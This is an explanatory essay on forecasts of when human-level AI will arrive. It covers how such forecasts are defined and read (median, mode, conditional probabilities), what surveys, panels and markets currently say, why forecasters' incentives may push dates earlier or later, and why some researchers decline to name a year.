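# Why people keep predicting the date of human-level AI, and how such forecasts can be judged

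## What a forecast of human-level AI says, and who makes one

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do what people can do. People have been predicting when it will arrive since the 1950s. These predictions are called timeline forecasts, or usually just "timelines" in the field. "What people can do" is too vague to put a date on, so each forecaster has to decide which tasks count, how well a machine must do them and sometimes at what price. Their definitions differ, and several labels have come into use for them.

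Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common label and has no agreed definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, use it for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in the largest surveys of AI researchers, sets a higher bar, which is that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor, from the same surveys, means that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Transformative AI is defined by its effect on society rather than by comparison with people. Convergence Analysis, a research group that favors the term, defines it as AI capable of changing society as much as the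 industrial or agricultural revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that outdoes people at nearly everything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, observes that "timelines" now usually refers to some version of superintelligence, so anyone comparing a current date with an AGI date from a few years ago may be comparing two different events.

### From a single year to a whole curve

The simplest forecast gives only a year. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in the annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027." Benaich gave no definition of AGI, as Lee points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), a Korean article on whether that prediction can be graded. A year alone also doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, who could be nearly certain or could see only one chance in five.

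A forecast is more informative when it gives a range and a confidence level. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2023 with 90% confidence that human-level AI would take 5 to 20 years. That means between 2028 and 2043, with a 10% chance of a date outside that range.

Forecasters who think in probabilities often report a median year, the year by which they give even odds that the event has happened. Half of their probability lies after that year, some of it possibly very long after, though people often misread the median as the year in which the forecaster expects the event. The most likely year, or mode, is the one with more probability than any other single year, which may still not be much. The median and the mode can be years apart, and mixing them up has caused confusion. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, told a detailed story in which superhuman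 AI arrives in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

The gap arises because human-level AI cannot arrive earlier than now but could be delayed for decades, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and tapers off over later ones. Suppose that someone in December 2026 gives it a 10% chance of arriving in 2027 and, for every later year, a 10% chance if it has not arrived by then. (This yearly chance is the hazard rate.) The probability of arrival is 10% for 2027, 9% for 2028 (a tenth of the remaining 90%), 8.1% for 2029, and lower for each year after that, so 2027 is the most likely year. But the chance that it has arrived by the end of 2032 is only 47%, and that chance does not pass 50% until 2033. The average arrival year is later still,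 2036, because a few very late outcomes raise the average. All three dates describe the same beliefs, and a reporter could accurately quote any of them.

Giving probabilities for several years avoids much of this. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, gave a 60% chance that AI would reach a milestone called the Automated Coder by January 2030, and an 80% chance that it would do so by January 2035. AI reaches this milestone when a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

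With enough such points, the forecast becomes a full probability distribution, which gives the median, the most likely year and other summaries. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, publishes one. In an older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), 1,499 forecasters placed a quarter of the probability before October 2026, half before April 2030 and three quarters before April 2038, with 1.7% left for dates after 2199. October 2026 has passed and the question is still open, but this does not refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 75% probability.

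News stories tend to use another form of forecast, the early end of a range. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote on the news site Nextgov that experts think superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year." Almost any wide forecast will support such a claim. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. The combined answers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A journalist could have accurately reported either that AI researchers saw a chance of human-level AI within four years or that they thought it was a generation away.

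### Who makes the forecasts, and what they say now

Individual researchers and company leaders get most of the attention. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI, and he confirmed it in March 2024. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A year later, Sarma and colleagues wrote that leaders of such companies expected it in one to four years. Anthropic has been unusually specific, predicting what it calls "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, wishes it were more precise, and explains why it will probably turn out to be wrong.

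Surveys collect many such judgments. The main series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts, which supplied the answers that Grace and colleagues analyzed. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeats the questions of 2016 and 2022 almost unchanged, so the rounds can at least be compared. It was still the latest large survey of experts when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, so its forecasts were made before most of the AI systems now in use existed.

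Unlike a survey, a panel questions the same people repeatedly. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute questions the AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel also includes members of the public, as well as superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on world affairs. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's most recent AGI dates.

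Anyone can take part in question platforms and prediction markets. Metaculus pools the probabilities people state, while on Manifold people trade on outcomes with play money. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question and its conditions but displays an "expected" year, about 2036 in one reading. That year is an average, not a median, so it is not directly comparable with the Metaculus date.

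Modeling groups derive dates from explicit assumptions about trends. The AI Futures Project extrapolates, among other things, how much AI speeds up software engineers. Epoch AI, a research institute, built an earlier model called the Direct Approach. The final forecasts still involve judgment, though. The AI Futures Project explained at the time that the model behind Halstead's August figures had produced probabilities of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and that Halstead thought these too confident and lowered them by hand.

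The latest figures from these producers cover most of a century.

| Source | Date of forecast | What is to arrive | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benaich, quoted by Lee | October 2026 | AGI, with no definition | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | late 2026 | First general AI system | Median April 2030 |
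| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | HLMI | Median 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | Median 2116 |

Some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions and the dates of the forecasts rather than from disagreement about AI. The last two rows come from a single survey, and much of the 69-year gap between them is due to wording. Opinions have also been changing fast. Around October 2025, the median forecast on the Metaculus question, which Matthew Barnett wrote in 2020, was October 2033, three and a half years later than it is now. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in the first months of 2026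 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

In November the group revised its forecasts sharply again, in response to an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI. Less than three months earlier Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given it even odds before 2029. The new forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, a condition that is easily lost in a headline.

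Forecasts also depend on who is asked, even when the term is the same. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, Epoch AI summed up one group of forecasters as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The published researchers in ESPAI, who were also asked about HLMI, had forecast 2047.

Forecasters still disagree after differences in wording, date and sample are accounted for. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The reaction to METR's estimate was a small example. Mowshowitz also thought shorter timelines were the right response, but he still put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

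### Reading one forecast: is it 2050?

The LEAP figures in the table are careful but easy to misread. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and in which year this would happen if it did. The median expert answered 80% to the first question. For the second, the experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

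The institute's own heading for this result includes the words "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050," and Lee likewise reports 2050 without the condition. A reader would naturally conclude that experts give even odds of AGI by 2050. They give less than that, because the 2050 applies only to the 80% of cases in which AGI wins recognition this century. To get the overall chance for any year, multiply:

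- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60, or 60%

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.50 ÷ 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so if the probability rises evenly between those years, their true median year is about 2057. With the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047, the superforecasters' overall chance by 2047 is again about 40%.

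These products are only rough, because the expert with the median answer to the first question may not have the median answer to the second. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 95%, 80% and 50% chance of being recognized this century. If it is, they give an 80%, 20% and 50% chance that this happens by 2050. Multiplying the medians, 80% and 50%, gives 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 76%, 16% and 25%, and the median of those is 25%. The exact figure for LEAP would require each panelist's pair of answers. Even so, 2057 is a better reading than 2050, which leaves out the first question.

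The multiplication also helps in comparing forecasts that come in different forms. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that by 2050 the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that AGI exists. The newer figure of roughly 40% by 2047 suggests a considerable shift toward earlier dates, though the two forecasts used different tests and may have come from partly different people.

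Within about six months of 2026, one well-informed source said 2027, and a panel of experts gave answers that implied even odds of human-level AI by a date thirty years later. Why do people keep making such forecasts when earlier ones have failed and current ones disagree this badly? And can anyone tell a good forecast from a bad one before the date arrives? Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Nearer predictions have begun to come due, and Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, has scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, despite their record on world affairs, underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were only a little too optimistic. It is much less clear how far a good score over 18 months should count in favor of a predicted date decades away.

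## Why the demand for dates survives failed predictions

The first thing to ask about a forecast of human-level AI is who wanted it and why. A ministry may need a date for planning, a company for raising money, and a campaigner for getting people's attention. Only some of these uses depend on the date being right, which is partly why failed predictions have done so little to discourage new ones.

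### Decisions that depend on timing

Much of the demand for dates comes from people who have decisions to make. A government that expects AI to displace many workers within five years has to start preparing now because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, better unemployment insurance and retraining programs take years of legislative and administrative work. Someone choosing a career has to guess whether a profession that takes ten years to enter will still need people. Investors in data centers commit money long before the buildings open. Sarma and colleagues also cite war games from 2024 in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how soon they expected it.

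Safety researchers often plan for earlier dates than they expect. Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, and that a year of safety work is worth five times as much if it does, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem. A year spent preparing for early arrival is then worth 0.20 × 5 = 1.0, and a year spent preparing for late arrival is worth 0.80 × 1 = 0.8. The researcher should plan for 2030 despite thinking it unlikely, and anyone who heard only the plans would infer a much earlier forecast than the researcher holds.

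People also dislike not knowing what will happen. Millner and Heyen (2017) observe that people often see being unable to predict the long run as a barrier to good decisions, and that it can cause distress and stall planning. They add that others may offer certainty when science cannot.

Some of the interest in dates has little to do with decisions. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), Holly Elmore, writing as leader of the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that most changes to timeline forecasts should not alter what anyone does, and that a plan that depends on every small change is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. Elmore thinks people keep returning to the subject because they want to have the right answer and because it feels like a game. This is plausible, but it is one campaigner's impression, and Elmore campaigns for an indefinite pause on frontier AI development, a policy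 that depends less on dates than most. Elmore makes an exception for careful estimates that inform someone's own work or help with outreach, and gives *AI 2027* as an example of outreach.

### Forecasts that outlived the evidence against them

Some customers go on wanting forecasts even when there is evidence that the forecasters have no special ability. Armstrong (1980), in *The Seer-Sucker Theory*, wrote that however much such evidence there is, "suckers will pay for the existence of seers." The theory rests on the claim that a little expertise improves forecasts of change but more does not, and Armstrong advised hiring the cheapest expert. In one study, trainee psychologists predicted how clients would fill out personality tests as well as psychologists with doctorates did, and both groups beat undergraduates. A *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for successful forecasting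 predicted 90 changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929 and got 45 right.

Armstrong suggests that some clients keep paying for forecasts because they want protection from blame more than accuracy, and nobody can fault them for consulting the best expert available. Many studies had found that psychiatrists could not predict which mental patients were dangerous, yet New York courts accepted the psychiatrist's opinion in 87% of cases. Other clients seem to want experts to agree with them. Administrators at six Michigan hospitals commissioned forecasts of how many beds they would need, followed their own expectations wherever the experts disagreed with them, and ended up with 50% too many beds.

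The theory only partly fits AI. An official who cites a large survey of AI researchers does have some protection from blame if the date is wrong. But most of Armstrong's evidence comes from finance and psychology, and he warned that the theory might not apply to every kind of forecasting. The study closest to AI covered 1,556 predictions published between 1890 and 1940, and it found that people with experience in the relevant field predicted social, technological, economic and political change slightly better than outsiders. Company leaders also did better than superforecasters over the 18 months that Todd scored, which counts against the idea that the cheapest expert is as good as any other. And hardly anyone pays for an AGI date. Companies and research groups give them away, so what the forecaster gains from making the prediction matters more than it did in Armstrong's cases.

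The US Army made Kenneth Arrow, later a Nobel laureate in economics, a weather officer in September 1943 and sent him to a research facility in Asheville, North Carolina, according to a history quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Kenneth Arrow, weather officer* (2018). In Arrow's own account, which appears in Mike Norman Economics' *Lars Syll — Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014), some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather for the following month. The statisticians in the group checked these forecasts and found them no better than chance. The forecasters were convinced and asked to stop making them. As Arrow remembered it, the reply was that the Commanding General knew the forecasts were no good but "needs them for planning purposes."

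Gardner and Tetlock (2011) retell the story slightly differently in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, where Arrow makes the discovery and warns his superiors. They use it to illustrate how little the buyers of forecasts care about accuracy, although Tetlock's research had given those buyers reason to care. In that study, about 280 experts made about 28,000 predictions, mostly about politics and economics. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same.

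Arrow does not explain how a worthless forecast could help anyone plan. Perhaps a large organization needs everyone to work from the same assumption, and any shared number will do. A company could use a shared AGI date this way when ordering chips and hiring staff. The economist John Cochrane, in a response to Gardner and Tetlock, objects to the habit of planning as if nothing but the forecast could happen. The general's planners could have used the month's usual weather and its range, and would have known how wrong they might be.

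The general knew his forecasts were bad because the Army's statisticians could compare each month's forecast with the weather that followed. Many old dates for human-level AI have passed without it, but we can infer fairly little from this about current forecasts, which rest on different evidence. Someone who plans around a current forecast therefore doesn't know how good it is.

### What a forecaster gains from an early date

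Jessica Taylor, who had worked in AI safety research, argued in the 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" that money and status push AI forecasts toward early dates. Projects that promise quick results get more funding. For example, the founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019, and the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Fear of a rival also increases funding. When Japan began its Fifth Generation computer project in 1982, the US Defense Department started a large program of its own, partly in response. Ten years later the Japanese project was fizzling out, and some American computer scientists said privately that colleagues had perhaps exaggerated the threat to win government support.

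Taylor also complained about how people in the field argued. One organization had said that AGI was probably less than 20 years away but that many of its reasons were too dangerous to publish, so outsiders could not check them. Critics of deep learning were told to propose an alternative or take their objections to academic conferences, neither of which has any bearing on whether they were right. Taylor thought that most of the people involved had talked themselves into believing what benefited them, and were not consciously lying.

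Among the essay's many replies, several objected that "scam" is the wrong word for a bias that people don't notice in themselves. One reader pointed out that many of the people with early dates worked for nonprofits or universities rather than companies, and another answered that those institutions also gain when the public needs guidance about a dangerous technology. A researcher whom Taylor had quoted said the quotation lacked its context, and Taylor added a note saying so. The strongest objection seems to be that someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about incentives to give late dates. Six years later, a reader who had shared some of Taylor's skepticism wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact, and that its boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their motives. Taylor worried most about the belief, held by 73% of technology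 executives in one survey, that AGI would arrive within ten years. Those ten years don't end until about 2029.

A claim is less informative when the speaker has an incentive to make it, though it may still be true. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that human-level AI is less than five years away. Suppose also that a company founder would say so in 90% of cases if it were true and in 80% of cases if it were not. Hearing the founder say it should raise the reader's probability only from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. If the founder gives a later date instead, the probability should fall to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10), or 33%. So a date that goes against the speaker's interest deserves much more attention than one that serves it.

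A company can use a predicted date to advise on policy, as Anthropic did in March 2025. Responding to a US government request for advice on a planned AI Action Plan, it predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in an October 2024 essay that such systems could come as early as 2026. In January 2026, at the Davos meeting of business and political leaders, he predicted that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe this as reaffirming the earlier timeline, although two years from that January is 2028, somewhat later than the company had told the government. Anthropic's use of the forecast in policy advice doesn't establish that it chose the date for that purpose, because a company that sincerely expected powerful AI within two years would have told the government the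 same thing.

A date also attracts readers. The people behind *AI 2027* ran a survey to choose its title, and one of them had become convinced that it should include the year. With hindsight, this person thought only one of their own three favorites would have been a better choice, *What Superintelligence Looks Like*, which has no year. The year in the published title is presumably one reason they later had to explain that 2027 was not their median.

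### What a forecaster gains from a late date

Late dates also have attractions, and one is respectability. AI has gone through "winters," periods when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much, and many who remember them regard early dates as hype that will discredit the field. One reply to Taylor argued that distant dates were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019, and listed Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks as prominent scientists who had said that AGI was far away. This position was comfortable because a researcher could say that AI would have profound practical uses, and deserved funding for them, without having to say what should be done about machines as capable as people.

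A late date is also safer for the forecaster, especially if it falls after they retire. Someone who predicts AGI for 2027 will be visibly wrong in 2028 if it has not arrived, while a prediction of 2070 can be proved wrong in the near future only if AGI arrives early, in which case most of the profession will have made the same mistake.

A distant date makes any new law look premature, which helps companies and politicians who oppose regulation. Sarma and colleagues set out serious arguments against early rules, which can favor large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers, and discourage research, a loss that nobody will ever be able to count. These harms are harder to justify if human-level AI is decades away, so late dates are useful to sincere opponents of regulation as well as self-interested ones. However, a large company may want rules that its smaller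 rivals cannot afford to follow, and then an early date would suit it better. Knowing that a forecaster has a commercial interest is therefore not enough to tell which way the forecast leans.

Officials can use a late date to put off spending. Sarma and colleagues note that waiting to see how AI affects jobs before preparing makes sense only if there is plenty of time. Officials who would prefer to wait therefore have a motive to believe that there is.

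Scientists may also have a rival approach to promote. In October 2024 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade" and might take much longer. LeCun argues that large language models cannot reach it and has proposed a different kind of system. Anyone who thinks a new approach is necessary will naturally give a later date, and will benefit if funders agree. Amodei thinks AI systems good at coding and research will build their successors, and he runs a company that sells such systems. In both cases belief and interest favor the same forecast, and an outsider cannot tell which came first.

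The replies to Taylor showed that eminent researchers had predicted distant dates, but not that any of them did so to avoid regulation or embarrassment. The claim that self-interest makes predicted dates too late is no better documented than the claim that it makes them too early.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast can also survive because people act on it and help to make it true, which social scientists call reflexivity. The standard example in computing is Moore's law, which began as an observation that the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a steady rate. The US semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and chipmakers, investors and governments planned their spending around them. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy," since every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep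 up with the predicted rate.

Early dates for AGI could work similarly by attracting money and talent. According to Sarma and colleagues, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have been investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s AI boom received about $500 million over a decade. The companies that spend the most today are often the ones that predict the earliest arrival, so their spending doesn't independently confirm the early dates. A company may also spend without believing the date if it thinks that losing the race would be a catastrophe and that there is even a small chance a rival will soon succeed.

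AGI differs from Moore's law, though, because a chipmaker could count transistors to see whether it was on schedule, and there is no such count for AGI. Companies can only keep their inputs on schedule, such as the computing power used to train leading models, which has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. More money brings the arrival date forward only if a shortage of money is limiting progress. If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, as LeCun believes, the spending may help much less. It could even slow progress if investors who were promised AGI by a certain year suddenly withdraw their funding when that year passes.

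An early forecast can also make itself wrong by prompting regulation. If a forecast of AGI in 2028 alarms legislators into restricting the training of powerful models, AGI will arrive later and the forecast will look like a mistake. Some of the people who publicize early dates hope for this. In finance, a forecast can have the opposite effect. Cochrane points out that if anyone knew a bank run would happen tomorrow, it would happen today. Sarma and colleagues do not estimate how large either effect is for AI. Because a forecast can change spending and laws, its date means little unless it states what it assumes about them. The AI Futures Project's November forecast does this at least in part, by making its date conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

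### Using a forecast without believing the year

Sarma and colleagues offer the best defense of the practice, and they accept most of these criticisms. They argue that some of the evidence behind the forecasts is informative and that even a doubtful forecast can help people prepare, but they do not ask anyone to trust a particular year. They rate six kinds of evidence that people cite about timelines, including scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it.

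| Kind of evidence | Robustness, according to Sarma and colleagues | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trends in computing power | High | Capability needs more than computing power |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational |
| The shift of forecasts toward earlier dates | High | Definitions vary and the groups of forecasters are biased |
| Continuation of scaling laws | Medium | The laws may fail when methods or tests change |
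| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a long way |
| Forecasts of economic impact | Low | Disciplines disagree, and nobody knows how fast AI will spread |

The "high" ratings describe how consistent and independent each kind of evidence is, not how accurately it predicts an arrival date. Computing power has grown steadily, but using that growth to predict a date requires an estimate of how much computing power human-level AI needs, and that estimate is as uncertain as the date itself. Two of the high ratings also look generous. Investment is hardly independent of the forecasts if the same companies supply both. On the shift toward earlier dates, Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them all to make the same error.

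Their argument about planning is stronger. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI the same way. This can work when people with different forecasts would still make the same choice. Suppose that an agency for testing dangerous AI systems would cost $1 billion, and would prevent $20 billion of harm if human-level AI arrived before 2030 but none if it came later. The agency is worth building if the chance of early arrival is above 5%, so someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support it. If the agency would prevent only $2 billion of harm, the threshold rises to 50%, and they should choose differently. The value of a better forecast therefore depends on where the threshold lies. Cochrane argues more generally that people should insure against an event according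 to how painful it would be as well as how probable it is.

Sarma and colleagues concede that this reasoning has limits, because anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can use it to justify almost any precaution. They also admit that many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready if human-level AI arrives in one to four years, as some company leaders expect. The arrival date therefore matters a great deal for a program that takes six years to build.

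Their more specific advice is to tie forecasts to choices. An official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that chance. In a medical example from *Why forecast*, an unconditional forecast gives the date of a person's death, while a conditional one gives the number of years by which smoking will bring it forward. A government would learn more from a forecast of how AI timelines change under different investment or diplomatic policies. Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence would force a plan to change. Plans that assume a late date, for example, would need revision once AI could complete multiweek software projects on its own or had substantially automated more than half of AI research. They don't want the response to be automatic, and they note that AI has already passed several once-remarkable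 milestones without any one of them changing policy dramatically. They would also time policies differently. In their view, security measures should respond as soon as a dangerous capability exists, support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say, and help for displaced workers can mostly wait for visible effects on jobs, provided that the programs already exist.

Language models drafted most of the text in which this advice appears. Sarma and colleagues gave outlines to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, then checked and revised the drafts. They corrected invented citations, outdated facts and overconfident claims, and saw no sign of a consistent bias in the errors. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made the three models, and the text reviews forecasts and investments by these companies. At least one mistake about definitions reached the published version. The summary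 defines HLMI correctly, but a later chapter describes it as machines doing most professions at least as well as a typical person, a much lower standard that comes from an older survey. It is unknown whether a model or a person introduced the mistake, but a reader who relied on that chapter would think that the median of 2047 from AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was for something considerably easier.

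### Which explanations have evidence behind them

The best-supported explanation is that people keep using forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Armstrong's courts and Arrow's general kept using them even when the evidence against them was available or accepted. Neither example concerns AI. For AI, the war games are the most direct evidence that dates affect the advice people give, and that effect would explain continuing demand even if every customer cared about accuracy.

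In another response to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson explains why firms turn down internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on sales or completion dates. He has tried to sell these markets to firms, which usually accept that the forecasts are cheap and more accurate but still aren't interested. He thinks a manager needs a coalition of supporters to keep a large project alive, and a recorded forecast of failure threatens that support. Managers who promise too much also often get more out of their teams, because they push harder when the work falls behind. An AGI date could be that kind of promise to a laboratory's staff. But Hanson was reasoning from experience with firms in general, and applying his explanation to AI laboratories is conjecture.

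Reflexivity has good support in the chip industry, where Moore described it himself. It is plausible for AI, but its size is unknown. The explanations based on self-interest are weaker still as evidence about any particular person. Taylor and the people who replied showed that forecasters could benefit from early or late dates, but not that anyone shifted a date in order to benefit. Showing that would require comparing company leaders' public and private statements, or checking whether their dates move before they raise money. Without such evidence, readers who suspect that a company chose its date to please investors have good reason to give that date little weight, but no reason to expect human-level AI any later than they did before.

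## Why many researchers decline to name a date

Some researchers refuse to say when AI will match people, and others will say so only in private. At a World Economic Forum meeting in Davos, someone asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, when superintelligent AI might arrive. Russell guessed that it would come within his children's lifetime. He reminded the audience that the meeting was under the Chatham House rule, which forbids people to repeat who said what, and that his remark was "strictly off the record." Less than two hours later, the *Daily Telegraph* published an article citing the remark, with pictures of "rampaging Terminator robots." Russell tells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019), and Dihal (2020) quotes its ending in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*.

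Russell gave the same estimate on the record in an NZ Herald article, which took "in my kid's lifetime" to mean the next 70 or 80 years. He admitted there that he was probably wrong. In Davos he had tried to control how people would use the estimate, and he failed even though it contained no year.

### Who declines, and what they say instead

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Ford asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI. Many were reluctant, saying that the path was highly uncertain and that nobody knew how many hurdles remained. Five refused to guess, sixteen gave a year on condition of anonymity, and two went on the record. Ray Kurzweil repeated his usual prediction of 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018),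 Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by 2029.

The two named answers were also the earliest and the latest of the 18. Someone who saw only those two would have known of predictions 11 and 182 years away, but not of the 16 in between. Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI* gives the average of all the guesses as 2099.

Missing answers can also make a survey look more complete than it is. *When Will AI Be Created?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes email interviews in which only 19 of 33 experts gave all the dates the interviewer asked for. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, a figure that excludes the other 14 experts.

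More recent refusals tend to come with explanations. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, but they decline to say when it will be developed. "There are easy calls and hard calls," they write in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, and they consider the date a hard call. They think nobody knows it, including people who are sure it is far away.

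In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord opened Forethought's *Broad Timelines* by saying that "no-one knows" when AI will transform the world. He then gave a median of 2038, with an 80% chance that it would happen between 3 and 100 years from then. Russell, in a podcast summarized in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), described AGI as several major breakthroughs away, which is an estimate of the progress still needed rather than the time it will take.

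Even people known for predicting early dates hedge when asked whether they stand by them. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei whhe stood by his prediction of Nobel-level AI by 2026 or 2027. Amodei replied that it is "always hard to know exactly when something will happen," but that he didn't think the prediction would turn out to be far off, according to the transcript in Versolexis' *The Day After AGI*.

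### How good the reasons are

The best reason for refusing to name a date is that nobody has a theory of what current AI is missing. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* states that no sophisticated formal method can produce a year. Scaling laws predict certain measures of performance, but nobody knows what value of those measures would amount to human-level intelligence. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built* quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as similarly admitting that the systems under discussion "don't exist" and that "we don't know how to build" them. It criticizes him for nevertheless speaking as if somebody will certainly build them soon.

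Predicting when people will have an idea is hard even for the best judges in a field. According to an account repeated in MIRI's 2013 essay, the mathematician David Hilbert told an audience in the early 1920s that probably everyone present would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that some would see Fermat's last theorem proved. He said nobody there would see a proof that √2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Hilbert had the order backwards, since the transcendence proof arrived within a few years, Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved when the essay appeared.

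But people can sometimes predict when something will be achieved without understanding how. In 1989 the chess master David Levy asked participants at the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. Only one of the 43 whose answers the essay counts chose the correct year, 1997. Twenty-eight chose later years, and one said never. Kurzweil extended the trend in how well programs played and was almost exactly right. However, chess had a steady trend and a clear test of success, and there is no agreed test for human-level AI. The lack of a theory is therefore a strong reason not to name a single year, but a weaker reason not to give a rough range.

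Another common reason is that human-level AI has no agreed definition. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "We've achieved AGI." Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that recent research papers contradict him. A month earlier, an article in *Nature* had argued that the best existing systems should count as AGI. By either Huang's definition or the article's, AGI already exists, so any forecast of a future date is wrong.

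Ord doesn't think this makes the concept useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can't say at which step they entered it, but from the valley they can see that they will need a rope. The concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord thinks this is already happening. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A researcher who objects to the word "AGI" could also name an event clear enough to forecast, so the objection only explains a refusal to answer the question as asked.

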